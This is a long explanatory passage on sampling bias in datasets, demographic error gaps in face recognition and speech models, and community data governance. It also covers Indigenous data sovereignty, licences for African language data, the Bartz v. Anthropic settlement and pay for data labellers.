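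error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the dataset and giving a particular answer, *f* is the fraction of the population that the dataset covers, and σ is the spread of the answers. The formula is an exact identity and assumes only that the recorded answers are true.

Suppose 230 million voters split evenly between two candidates. A website collects the opinions of 1% of them, but the first candidate's supporters are slightly more likely to answer, so 1.05% of them respond, compared with 0.95% of the second candidate's. Of the 2.3 million answers, 52.5% favor the first candidate, which is 2.5 points too high. In the formula, ρ is about 0.005, the middle term is √(0.99/0.01), or about 9.95, and σ is 0.5. Their product is about 0.025, or 2.5 points.

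A random sample of 400 people would typically miss by the same 2.5 points, since its standard error is 0.5/√400. The 2.3 million answers therefore carry about as much information as 400 random ones, although the usual formula would give them a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point. Meng found a correlation of about this size, −0.005, in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, where Trump's voters were slightly less likely to report their choice.

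The number of records affects the error only through the fraction of the population covered. If the same 2.3 million answers came from a country of 4.6 million voters, the middle term would be 1 and the error a quarter of a point. Random sampling works differently because it keeps ρ close to zero, and even closer in larger populations. Meng compares it to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup is well stirred.

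In the invented city, the released recordings underrepresent language D, which makes up 2% of the recorded hours but only 0.7% of the hours that callers released. If an official used the released hours to estimate how much of the help line's work is in D, ρ would be about −0.10, and the 5,480 released hours would give an estimate about as accurate as 120 randomly chosen hours. A test score is also an average, so the formula applies to test sets too. If the callers who refused tend to speak less clearly than those who agreed, the city will underestimate the error rate however many released calls it tests.

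### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Survey researchers can rarely calculate ρ, because they would already need to know the true answer. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, since American health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count of adults who had received a first dose.

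| Survey | Usual number of responses | How it found people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | A request in the news feeds of Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to households whose contact details the Census Bureau had | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Post to a sample of all addresses, with tablets for people who had no internet | 4.2 points |

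In April 2021, the Delphi-Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses estimated vaccination only as accurately as a random sample of fewer than ten people would have. Its organisers had said they designed it mainly to compare places and track changes over time, but it overestimated both the level of vaccination and its rise. In March, its ranking of the states barely agreed with the official one.

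Reweighting could repair only part of this. Adults without a university degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and Delphi-Facebook underrepresented them by nearly 20 points and didn't adjust for education. The Census Bureau adjusted for education and race, yet its estimate was more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues reweighted the March Axios-Ipsos answers using only the variables Delphi-Facebook used, age and gender. The result was 2 points too high, while Delphi-Facebook's own estimate was 11 points too high. Most of the difference must therefore have come from whom the organisers reached.

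Small surveys can be unreliable too. Bradley and colleagues checked three more small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the official figure. The official count had errors because states reported late, but a 10% error would not explain gaps this large.

The same limit applies to the city. It can give its 40 hours of D extra weight, but that only makes the callers who agreed count for more. If they are mostly young people who are comfortable with officials, the model will mostly learn their speech.

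### How error falls with more examples

Meng's formula concerns averages, and training a model is a different problem, which he left for separate work. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, studied how a model's error on one group depends on the make-up of its training data. They describe it with three terms:

error on a group ≈ *a* × (the group's own examples)^(−*p*) + *b* × (all examples)^(−*q*) + *c*

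The first term covers what a model can learn only from the group itself, such as the words of language D. The second covers what it can learn from anyone, such as the hiss of a phone line. The last term is the error that remains no matter how much data engineers collect. Because *p* and *q* are positive, each additional example helps less than the one before.

This gives small groups a claim to more than their population share of the examples. Rolf and colleagues show that if groups differ only in size, the training mix with the lowest average error gives each group a share proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(*p* + 1). If *p* is 1, a group that forms 10% of the population should supply 25% of the examples, since √0.1 is a third of √0.9. The large group has so many examples that losing some hardly affects its error, so the argument doesn't depend on treating groups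 equally.

Rolf and colleagues tested the idea on five datasets, changing the mix of two groups while keeping the total size fixed. In one, a model had to tell from a picture whether something travels by air or on land, and the two groups were animals and vehicles. In another, it had to spot malignant skin lesions in older and younger patients. Average error stayed nearly flat over a wide range of mixes, but rose sharply when animals made up less than about 10% of the first dataset or older patients less than about 20% of the second. The error within each group changed much more with the mix.

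Engineers who can't collect more data often give a small group's examples extra weight during training. This helped most when the group was nearly absent, but it helped less than a better mix of groups in the data, and it made predictions of readers' book ratings worse.

Rolf and colleagues also tried to predict the best mix from a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books. They fitted the curve to this sample and used it to choose the mix for a larger dataset. On average, this gave a lower error on the worse-served genre than equal or proportional shares did, without raising the overall error. But when they repeated the pilot ten times, the recommended share of one genre in a dataset of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A pilot can show whether more examples help a group, but a city shouldn't commit its budget to the exact percentage the pilot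 suggests.

### The invented city divides its hours

For the invented city, assume a simple version of the rule, in percentage points:

error = 5 + 100 / √hours

The rule assumes that the error for each language depends only on that language's recorded hours and never falls below 5%. A real recogniser would also learn something from the other languages, so the rule overstates the differences between them. The last column of the table weights each language by its share of the recorded hours.

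| How the city picks 1,000 hours | Hours in A / B / C / D | Error in A | Error in B | Error in C | Error in D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the released hours | 766 / 182 / 44 / 7.3 | 8.6 | 12.4 | 20.1 | 42.0 | 11.0 |
| All 40 hours of D, with the extra taken from A | 734 / 182 / 44 / 40 | 8.7 | 12.4 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 10.6 |
| The lowest possible average | 575 / 250 / 135 / 40 | 9.2 | 11.3 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 10.2 |
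| As equal as the released hours allow | 360 / 360 / 240 / 40 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 20.8 | 10.6 |

Most people would call the random draw fair, but it gives D's speakers a recogniser that gets 42% of words wrong. Moving 33 hours from A to D halves that error and raises A's error by a tenth of a point. The third option follows Rolf and colleagues' formula, which would give D 53 hours with *p* equal to ½. The city has only 40 hours for D because few of D's speakers agreed, so the rest of the budget goes to the other three languages in the same proportions. Compared with the random draw, this option raises A's error by 0.6 points and lowers the error for every other language.

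The city takes the third option. There is a good argument for the fourth, which brings A, B and C within about a point of each other, but it raises the error for the people who make most of the calls by another 1.1 points.

None of the options gets the error in D below 20.8%. To match A's 8.7%, D would need about 734 hours, but the help line recorded only 200 in the whole year. The city also has to keep some of the 40 hours for testing. If it holds back ten, the error in D rises to 23.3%, but without them the city couldn't measure that error.

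### Error gaps in face analysis since 2018

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess whether a person in a photograph is male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Developers had been unlikely to notice this gap with the test sets they had. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard set of faces, which a US government agency had released as a geographically diverse collection, and 86.2% of another. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% and 7.4%, respectively. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with skin tones at opposite ends of the scale. The set has good coverage but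 does not represent any wider population, since few people are members of parliament. The portraits were easy to analyze because they had steady light and showed people facing the camera, so the gap was probably not due to bad photographs.

After the study, companies collected more pictures of the groups on which their programs had performed poorly. This reduced the errors and often improved overall accuracy too. Collecting pictures of people's faces without their consent is quick but raises other problems.

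Those figures are now eight years old, and they concern software that guesses gender. Police and border agencies use a different technology, face search, which compares a photograph with a database. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that developers submit. In 2019 it found that most had different error rates for different groups. By late 2025 the size of the gap depended heavily on the algorithm. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) compares how often algorithms wrongly match a person who isn't in the database to somebody who is. One algorithm did this about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and 19 times as often for West African women. For another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

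Part of that gap comes from the different group sizes in the test. NIST's database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, and a larger group offers more chances of a false match. If false matches mostly occur within a group, this could explain a factor of about three, which leaves most of the 200-fold gap unexplained. NIST warns that the figures don't carry over to other databases.

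More varied training data would address only some of these errors. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches between different people happen even in excellent photographs and can result from too few examples of a group in the training data. Failures to match two photographs of the same person depend much more on the pictures themselves. A camera that underexposes dark skin, or that nobody has adjusted for a very tall person, causes these failures whatever the training data.

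The problem came to light in Britain in late 2025. The National Physical Laboratory tested the facial recognition algorithm that police forces use to search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs. At a lower threshold, where the software reports weaker resemblances as matches, searches for people not in the database returned false matches 0.04% of the time for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

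The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias" and would test it early in 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said it was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier about the existing system's bias. Police forces already knew about the bias. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, a preference that better training data can't fix.

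The gaps matter because people act on the matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that followed a mistaken face match. One of those arrested was Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and was held for 11 hours for a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. For software that estimates age, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that both average errors and gaps between groups fell in the newest algorithms that developers submitted to NIST.

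### Whose judgements the labels record

A dataset also represents the people who labelled it. If they all come from one group, the model learns that group's judgements about everyone. Perspective API, a tool that rates how toxic a comment is, gave disproportionately high scores to tweets with features of African American English. *Advancing Data Equity* (Cunningham, Shao et al., 2025) cites this as a case of bias that enters through transcription and labelling. Adding more tweets by Black Americans would not have helped if the same people had rated them in the same way.

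The usual remedy, recruiting a more varied group of labellers, does little if developers then combine the labels by majority vote. Suppose speakers of a dialect make up 10% of a pool, and three people chosen at random label each comment written in it. The chance that at least two of the three speak the dialect is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. On the other 97.2% of comments, people who don't speak the dialect could decide the label. Developers could instead send comments in a dialect to people who speak it, or keep every label so that later users can see where people disagreed.

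Either choice requires knowing who the labellers are, and developers often don't. Cunningham and colleagues surveyed 47 American practitioners who work with language data and held a discussion with five more engaged ones. They describe persistent tension between commercial aims and commitments to fairness, and cite earlier research in which missing information about labellers was one of the main obstacles to diversity. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) list the facts that developers could disclose about their data and the laws that require each one, but they name no law that requires details of who labelled the data and how much they earned.

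The invented city promised D's speakers that its transcribers would live elsewhere. This protects callers' privacy, but the transcribers may speak a different regional form of D and write down the wrong word. The city therefore asks two transcribers to work separately on the same five hours of D. D's speakers on the panel settle the differences, using short clips that reveal nothing about the caller. The city also records which regional form each transcriber grew up with.

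### Contested categories

Anyone who divides a budget between groups must first decide what the groups are, and there is no neutral list. Buolamwini and Gebru avoided racial categories because these vary between countries and change over time, and because people who identify as Black in the United States have many skin tones. They used a six-point scale from dermatology, though three of its types can apply to people perceived as white, which leaves three for the whole variety of darker skin. They then merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker". They used two gender labels because the companies whose classifiers they tested did, though those companies didn't explain whether they meant sex or gender identity.

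NIST has no record of ethnicity and uses country of birth instead. It chose countries with little recent migration between continents and grouped them into regions, so one "West African" group includes people born in Ghana, Senegal, Nigeria and other countries, though Nigeria alone has many ethnic groups. It left out people born in Britain, France or the United States, so readers can learn little directly about Black women born in London from its figures for West African women.

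These are real defects, but having no categories may be worse. Without a crude division into lighter and darker skin, Buolamwini and Gebru couldn't have found a gap of more than 30 points in error rates.

Sorting the city's calls into four languages has the same weakness. Some callers switch between A and D mid-sentence, but the city's call log records only one language per call. If staff mark such calls as A, the 40 hours of D will contain only people who never switch, and the recogniser may fail for those who do. The city asks transcribers to mark the language of each sentence.

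### Balance without effect, and accuracy without fairness

Representative data is sometimes unnecessary. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained models that had already learned a task, using eleven datasets of equal size with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. A model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the additional training included any of them. But a model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source if it had been trained on none from that source.

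The explanation that fitted the difference was how differently the model already represented the two groups. A model turns each picture into a list of numbers before it decides. If healthy older patients and healthy younger patients produce similar numbers, whatever the model learns about one group also helps it with the other. Three other common explanations didn't fit. A group's gain from more data didn't consistently depend on whether the group was rare in the original training data, whether the model did badly on it at the start, or whether it had an unusual mix of diagnoses.

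Alloula and colleagues' simplest demonstration used handwritten digits coloured red or green, which a model had to sort into odd and even. Changing the mix of digits above and below five made a large difference, but changing the mix of colours made none, because colour has nothing to do with whether a number is odd. They also proved a limit for models of this kind. If the separation between two groups' numbers, among cases with the same correct answer, is at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1, then changing the mix of groups can change the accuracy on either group by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. With a separation of 0.02, that is four percentage points plus the overall change.

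They then used this measure to predict which groups to balance in two large radiology models. Balancing the type of X-ray view or procedure raised accuracy by two or three points, while balancing gender or race had little effect. Their experiments cover only yes-or-no tasks with two groups at a time, and they point out that "white" and "non-white" may be too coarse to reveal a real effect. They also warn that someone could use the result to avoid paying for data on marginalised groups. For the invented city, the four languages are probably more like the digits than the colours, since a recogniser trained on A learns few words of D. The city can check this by training on 10, 20 and 30 hours of D and seeing whether the error falls.

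Representative data may still lead to unfair outcomes. Suresh and Guttag's engineer, whose model learned from prejudiced ratings of job candidates, would have had the same problem with a perfect sample. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the normal premium for two-thirds of the normal benefit, and defended this with census figures that showed higher mortality among Black Americans. Chasalow and Levy recount two arguments made by activists, who won laws against the practice in several northern states. One was that figures from the era of slavery couldn't predict the lives of free people, which is an objection to unrepresentative data. The other was that equal treatment was a matter of right, which would have held even if the figures had been accurate and up to date.

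People may also want to avoid being included, because good coverage of a group makes it easier to watch that group. A 2019 workshop on the subject was titled "Please Don't Include Us". Cunningham and colleagues discuss a related worry, "diversity-washing", in which a developer improves a dataset's numbers without asking the community or giving it any say. Some of the invented city's D speakers may have refused for similar reasons. A recogniser that gets half their words wrong will work badly for them when they need help, but it also makes their calls much harder to search.

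## Sharing control and benefit with the people the data come from

Callers in the invented city can refuse the use of their own recordings, but they have no say in what the city does with language D as a whole. Some speakers will want a say, because the recogniser will transcribe all of them, whether or not they agreed. Indigenous peoples have the most developed claims to collective authority over data, and several newer schemes for other communities borrow from theirs.

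### Why a group might have rights over data

In the 1990s a researcher at Arizona State University took DNA samples from more than 400 members of the Havasupai Tribe to look for a genetic link to diabetes, and found none. The researcher later directed analyses of the same samples for schizophrenia. When the tribe found out, it sued, alleging that its members had never given informed consent to the schizophrenia research. Lovett, Lee and colleagues recount the case in a chapter of *Good Data*. They write that the parties settled out of court, but that a ban on genetics research among the Havasupai and other tribes outlasted the lawsuit.

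Better consent forms would have solved only part of the problem. A published link between the Havasupai and schizophrenia could change how employers and doctors saw every member of the small tribe, so a donor who agreed to the second study would in effect have been agreeing for the others too. Viljoen's tattoo example raises the same difficulty, but unlike strangers with similar tattoos, the Havasupai have a government to speak for them.

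States have also long counted Indigenous peoples for their own purposes. New Zealand's early censuses counted "half-castes" to support a policy of racial amalgamation, and Canada's Indian Act led to official lists of First Nations and Inuit people. In 2017 Australia disbanded the national group that advised on Indigenous health data, and two years later Lovett and colleagues found that nothing had replaced it.

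Indigenous scholars base their claims on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The General Assembly adopted it in 2007 by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The four were Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, all of which have since endorsed it. Three of its articles bear most directly on data:

- Article 18 gives Indigenous peoples the right to take part in decisions that affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures.
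- Article 19 obliges states to consult those representatives, in order to obtain free, prior and informed consent, before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them.
- Article 31 gives them the right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge.

None of these articles mentions data, and a declaration doesn't bind states as a treaty does. The argument for extending the articles to health records or census tables is that a people can't govern itself, or judge how a proposed law would affect it, if only the state has the figures. This argument is strong for a nation with its own government but weaker for people who share only a language or an illness.

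### OCAP, Te Mana Raraunga and CARE

First Nations in Canada pioneered the modern rules for community control of data. In 1995, tired of outside experts speaking with authority about their lives, they demanded control of the data as a condition of a government health survey. Their model became OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), a name they trademarked to stop others from using it. Ownership means that information about a First Nation belongs to it collectively. Control covers how others collect, use and disclose the data. Access means that First Nations can see any data about them. Possession means that the data are held within First Nations' jurisdiction. It probably has the most practical force, because a nation that holds the files can refuse a request without anyone else's help.

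First Nations organisations now design, run and analyse their own regional health survey, and a First Nations data centre gives access to unpublished records from it. OCAP has had less effect on data that the government already holds, such as the census.

Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, dates from 2015. Lovett and colleagues summarise its principles under these Māori terms:

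- *Whakapapa* and *whanaungatanga*: recognising that the material, natural and spiritual worlds are connected.
- *Rangatiratanga*: the right of Māori and their tribes (*iwi*) to own, access, control and possess data from or about them and their surroundings.
- *Kotahitanga*: a collective vision and unity of purpose.
- *Manaakitanga*: ethical use of data to advance Māori wellbeing.
- *Kaitiakitanga*: sustainable stewardship, or guardianship, of data.

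The second principle contains all four parts of OCAP. The others concern relationships and duties, which OCAP leaves out.

The CARE principles were an attempt to write rules for Indigenous peoples everywhere. Researchers and practitioners, many of them Indigenous, drafted them at a workshop in Botswana in November 2018. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* sets out their reasons. The drafters thought the FAIR principles dealt adequately with the data themselves, so they concentrated on people and purpose (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020, *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*). The right-hand column applies each principle to the Havasupai samples.

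| Principle | What it asks for | The Havasupai samples |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Data help Indigenous peoples to develop and innovate, to govern themselves and involve their citizens, and to reach fairer outcomes | The tribe gains from the diabetes research, perhaps through better clinics |
| Authority to control | Others recognise the peoples' rights in their data. The peoples get the data they need to govern, and set the rules for data that others hold | The tribe's government decides whether anyone may test the samples for something new |
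| Responsibility | People who work with the data build respectful relationships, strengthen the community's own data skills, support its languages and cultures, and publish evidence of the benefits | The university trains tribal members and reports every use to the tribe |
| Ethics | Indigenous peoples themselves weigh harms, benefits and future uses, at every stage | The tribe considers the risk of stigma before the schizophrenia study begins |

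The drafters define Indigenous data to include information about lands, skies and animals as well as people, so a satellite survey of a tribe's forest would count.

Researchers can't check whether a project meets the CARE principles without talking to the people concerned, though they can check a file against the FAIR principles alone. In 2021 Carroll and colleagues reported that no process existed for assessing whether a project met the CARE principles, and hoped for criteria as early as 2022. Imperial College London's *Understanding the CARE Principles* (2026) still describes them as less well known than FAIR, and suggests that building trust takes longer than most research grants last. There has been some technical progress, including a 2025 standard from the engineers' association IEEE for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data.

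### CARE in a national study

The Mayi Kuwayu study follows Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in Australia over the long term to learn how culture affects their health and wellbeing. Most of its chief investigators are Aboriginal. Before settling its questions, the team held 24 focus groups across the country to ask which aspects of culture mattered and whether the wording was appropriate. A governance group of investigators, Aboriginal partner organisations and community representatives oversees the use of the data and is developing the rules for storage, access and release.

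The study therefore gives Indigenous people authority over the choice of questions and the approval of later uses, which the Havasupai did not have. It would not fully satisfy OCAP, because the Australian National University houses the study and, under university policy, shares ownership of the data with the participants. Lovett leads the study and described these arrangements with colleagues while it was still new, so their account is better evidence of how the study was designed than of how the governance group handles a researcher it wants to refuse.

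### Instruments and how they operate

Communities without a national study of their own have other means of sharing control, most of which rest on permission to copy.

| Instrument | Who decides | What a user must do | On breach | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaitiakitanga licence | Te Hiku Media, as guardian | Keep to uses that fit Māori customs and help the language | Te Hiku Media can refuse further access | Māori speech tools, and newer licences modelled on it |
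| Nwulite Obodo licence | The dataset's provider, ideally with the community | Give credit and share changes on the same terms. In rich countries, pay or provide a benefit first | Rights end automatically but return if the user complies within 30 days | One dataset |
| Esethu licence | The dataset's makers | Researchers give credit and share alike. Companies outside Africa pay | Research rights end automatically | One dataset of 10 hours |
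| Community data covenant | The research team | State the purpose, sign an agreement and avoid banned uses | A claim for breach of the agreement | None yet |
| Traditional Knowledge Labels | The community | Read the label and respect it | No legal penalty | In use at the Library of Congress and elsewhere |
| Data trust | A trustee, who must act in the beneficiaries' interests | Meet the trustee's terms | Beneficiaries can take the trustee to court | Mostly legal obstacles |
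| Data cooperative | Members, by vote | Meet the members' terms | The cooperative can end access or sue | Few |

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, also builds language software. Its *Kaitiakitanga License* rejects open access on the grounds that by opening its tools and data "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". The terms vary by product. People who record themselves in Rongo, a pronunciation app, make Te Hiku Media the guardian of the recordings, which it may use only for purposes that fit the licence's values and promote the Māori language. Organisations that upload recordings to Kaituhi, a transcription tool, remain guardians of their own data, but they may not use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Te Hiku Media gives priority to access requests from Indigenous communities.

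The Nwulite Obodo licence grew out of a copyright problem. Masakhane, a network of researchers who build software for African languages, had been using JW300, a collection of translated texts from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. The lawyer Melissa Omino recalls in *The NOODL license* that the site's copyright notice excluded text mining, so the researchers had to give up sentences in their own languages because an American organisation owned them, and they began to collect their own data. Omino and Chijioke Okorie then designed a licence for such data that treats users differently according to where they are. In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (2025), they defend this as fairer than treating everyone alike.

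Under that licence, anyone in a country that the World Bank doesn't classify as high-income may use the data for free. Everyone else must first give the provider a benefit, such as money, computing power or training. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, by CIPIT, the Kenyan research centre that helped write the licence, adds that contributors can fill in a "split sheet" at the start, recording who did what and the percentage each should receive.

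Tarkowski (2026), in *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, found that the licence was used for one dataset, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about 5 million people speak in Kenya. People who helped to make the dataset chose the licence in workshops. The Mozilla Foundation, whose projects supported the licence, commissioned the report. Tarkowski is sympathetic to the licence but still finds it unclear what benefit a user owes. Chinese AI companies owe nothing under the licence because China doesn't count as a high-income country.

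Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025), in *The Esethu Framework*, instead favour African companies. Anyone may use their recordings of isiXhosa, a South African language, for research. Companies need a separate commercial licence, and pay for it unless they have their headquarters in Africa or their largest shareholding is African. The agreement between the makers commits all the proceeds to producing more data. Eight paid speakers recorded the first 10 hours, and training an existing speech recogniser on these recordings reduced its word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%.

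Rajab and colleagues also project that reinvested fees could turn those 10 hours into 893 within a year, although they report no fee income so far. They assume monthly revenue that starts at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grows by 20% a quarter. On those figures alone, a year's revenue would be about 16% of the original cost (3 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.73)), which would pay for less than two more hours at the original price, so the projection must depend on assumptions the paper doesn't spell out.

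Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of Care*, helped three organisations of people with dwarfism or impaired vision write licences for collections of 400 photographs each. The organisations had reason to be careful, since others have used image generators to invent influencers with Down syndrome and sell sexual content. They started from a Creative Commons licence and added clauses on permitted uses, banned sectors and respectful portrayal. The study found that this made the choices easier to understand, but the organisations still worried about how anyone would monitor compliance.

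A covenant attaches promises to data access. Johnson, Reddick and Smith (2025), in *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inference Quality Benchmark*, plan one for a survey of Black Americans' values and knowledge, meant for testing language models. It would ban uses including predictive policing, immigration enforcement, credit scoring and tenant screening. A sample of the questions would be public, but anyone who wanted the full dataset would have to explain how they would use it and how that would benefit the community.

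A community can attach a Traditional Knowledge Label, a digital tag, to an item in a library's or museum's catalogue, for example to say that people should hear a song only in a certain season. The labels depend on persuasion because nobody can sue over them. But the community can use one to correct a record that a collector made a century ago without its permission, which a licence on new data can't do.

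Trusts and cooperatives can negotiate for many people. Choksi and colleagues note that under the GDPR people can't yet transfer some of their rights, such as the right to erasure, to a trustee. A cooperative lets members vote instead of relying on a trustee's judgement, but it depends on members taking part.

All these instruments apply to data, but a model lasts longer than the permission to train it. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) distinguishes consent to training from control over who may adapt, deploy, pass on or withdraw the resulting model. A community could approve every recording in a training set and still have no say when the developer sells the model to the police.

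### Payment to authors after the fact

Many creators did not learn that their work had been used until training was over. Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over pirated copies of books. According to Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, the court held that training on the books was fair use, meaning it needed no permission, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, as reported in the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

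The *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement fund covers 482,460 listed works, and authors and publishers claimed 440,490 of them, or 91.3% (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026). Lawyers' fees take $100 million (Authors Alliance, *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval*, 2026), leaving about $3,200 per claimed work before expenses. Because the fund is fixed, each late claim reduced everyone's share. The Authors Guild calculated that payments would have been around $4,876 if claims had stopped at the 54% reached in mid-March.

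Pawlak (2026) reports in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* that the judge overruled all 53 objections and that rightholders withdrew only 1,802 works. In August, the claimants' lawyers expected the first payments no earlier than the end of the year, with about 70% paid in a first stage and the rest later, because Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027 (Pawlak, 2026).

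This is far more money than any community licence has raised, but it compensates authors for piracy, not for training, so a developer who buys a copy of each book may owe nothing similar. It gives authors no control over the models. It also does not pay the people whose forum posts, recipes and reviews went into training sets, because they had no listed book.

### Paying the people who label data

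People who label data contribute to a dataset too, often on poor terms. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) cites the Fairwork project's 2025 ratings, in which only 4 of 16 online work platforms paid at least the local minimum wage. A worker who later founded her own labelling company told the researchers that new firms bid very low to win contracts, so firms that pay properly lose them.

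Chandhiramowuli and colleagues studied an exception, Tattle, an Indian civic technology group that builds datasets for detecting online abuse and recruits people who have experienced that abuse or worked with its victims. One researcher spent eight months with Tattle in 2024, helped design its pay rules and took part in interviews with 12 contributors and staff. In one project, 23 social workers, journalists, psychologists and others were to write 2,000 prompts in Hindi to test whether chatbots respond safely to hate and sexual crime.

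Tattle paid contributors 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual Indian rate for such work, and later shared out the remaining budget. Contributors saw the material only in weekly 90-minute workshops, and Tattle offered them counselling. Contributors also changed the datasets' categories, which workers paid per item to apply a fixed set of labels could not have done. In a separate list of slurs, contributors pointed out that some words insult women by demeaning sex work, and they proposed "profession" as a new label.

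Funders considered Tattle expensive, and Tattle thought it was unlikely to get money for larger datasets. Even if all 23 contributors had attended all six workshops, their pay, including the extra payment, would have been about 190 rupees ($2) per prompt. Staff and counselling added to the cost, which looks high mainly in comparison with the rates that Tattle set out to reject.

The study can't show that better pay produced better data, because nobody made a comparable dataset at the usual rate. Many contributors also had other jobs, and one professor called the payment "like a gift or a prize". Someone who relies on data labeling for income would see the payment differently, and a former contributor turned the project down because the pay was too low.

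### Who speaks for a community

Carroll and colleagues distinguish between Indigenous nations, which hold rights, and groups such as charities and businesses, which have an interest but no sovereignty. That distinction settles who speaks for the Havasupai, but not who speaks for the 5 million speakers of Dholuo, only a tiny fraction of whom chose the licence in workshops. The Esethu agreement commits the money to the language but leaves the decisions to the dataset's makers. In the disability project, one lead made the final decisions for each organisation, and two of the three leads belonged to the community they represented.

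People who contribute data may not want to govern it. Tattle hoped its contributors would help govern the datasets, but most thought Tattle should make those decisions. Many of them faced physical violence or caste discrimination in their work, and cared less about who licensed a list of slurs. Most would have let social media companies use the list for free if that protected a few more people. One contributor disagreed and wanted more control over the licence.

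*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes assemblies, in which a cross-section of the affected people hears evidence and tries to agree. In its hypothetical example, a platform doesn't know whether the consent its users gave earlier covers training on their photographs, so the national data protection authority convenes an assembly to decide. A developer would find it harder to handpick an assembly than a panel of friendly experts, but no authority is yet required to run one.

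Without a community body, the engineer or company that holds the files usually decides for the whole group, and is no more representative than a community spokesperson. The risk that a spokesperson will represent the group badly is a good reason for elections, short terms and each person's right to refuse.

### Whether a licence survives copying

Jewitt and colleagues traced licence labels through 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application. Permissive licences, which require little more than credit, remained at the end of the chain 95.1% of the time. Every category of licence with stronger obligations remained less than 7% of the time. None of the 89 models built on Wukong100m, a collection of images whose terms forbid commercial use, kept that restriction. Licences that ban uses such as surveillance disappeared in nearly 96% of the steps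 from model to application.

These figures describe labels, which a developer can drop without breaking the law, and courts have not settled how far a dataset's terms bind a model trained on it. But a programmer who never sees a ban on surveillance can't take it into account. Most breaches would also be hard to discover. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data.

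A licence's force also depends on the legal right behind it. If other American courts agree that training is fair use, a developer with a lawful copy of a community's recordings could train on them regardless of the licence's terms, unless the developer had accepted those terms as a contract.

The best way for communities to keep control of their data is to hand out fewer copies. Te Hiku Media offers speech recognition as a service, which lets others benefit while it keeps the recordings, and First Nations insist on possession for a similar reason. Holding the data themselves takes servers, staff and years of funding, which many communities lack. The speakers of a small language would struggle to prove that their ten hours of recordings were in a model at all, whereas the writers in the Bartz case had identifiable books, a published list and lawyers. Okorie and Omino place some hope in outreach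 because they think many users would comply if they understood the terms. That is plausible for universities but less so for companies in a hurry.

### Whether control shuts out useful research

Advocates of open data objected that the Nwulite Obodo licence would close off a shared resource. Tarkowski disagrees because anyone can still use the data on published terms. But the two African licences would each exclude different people.

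| User | Nwulite Obodo licence | Esethu licence |
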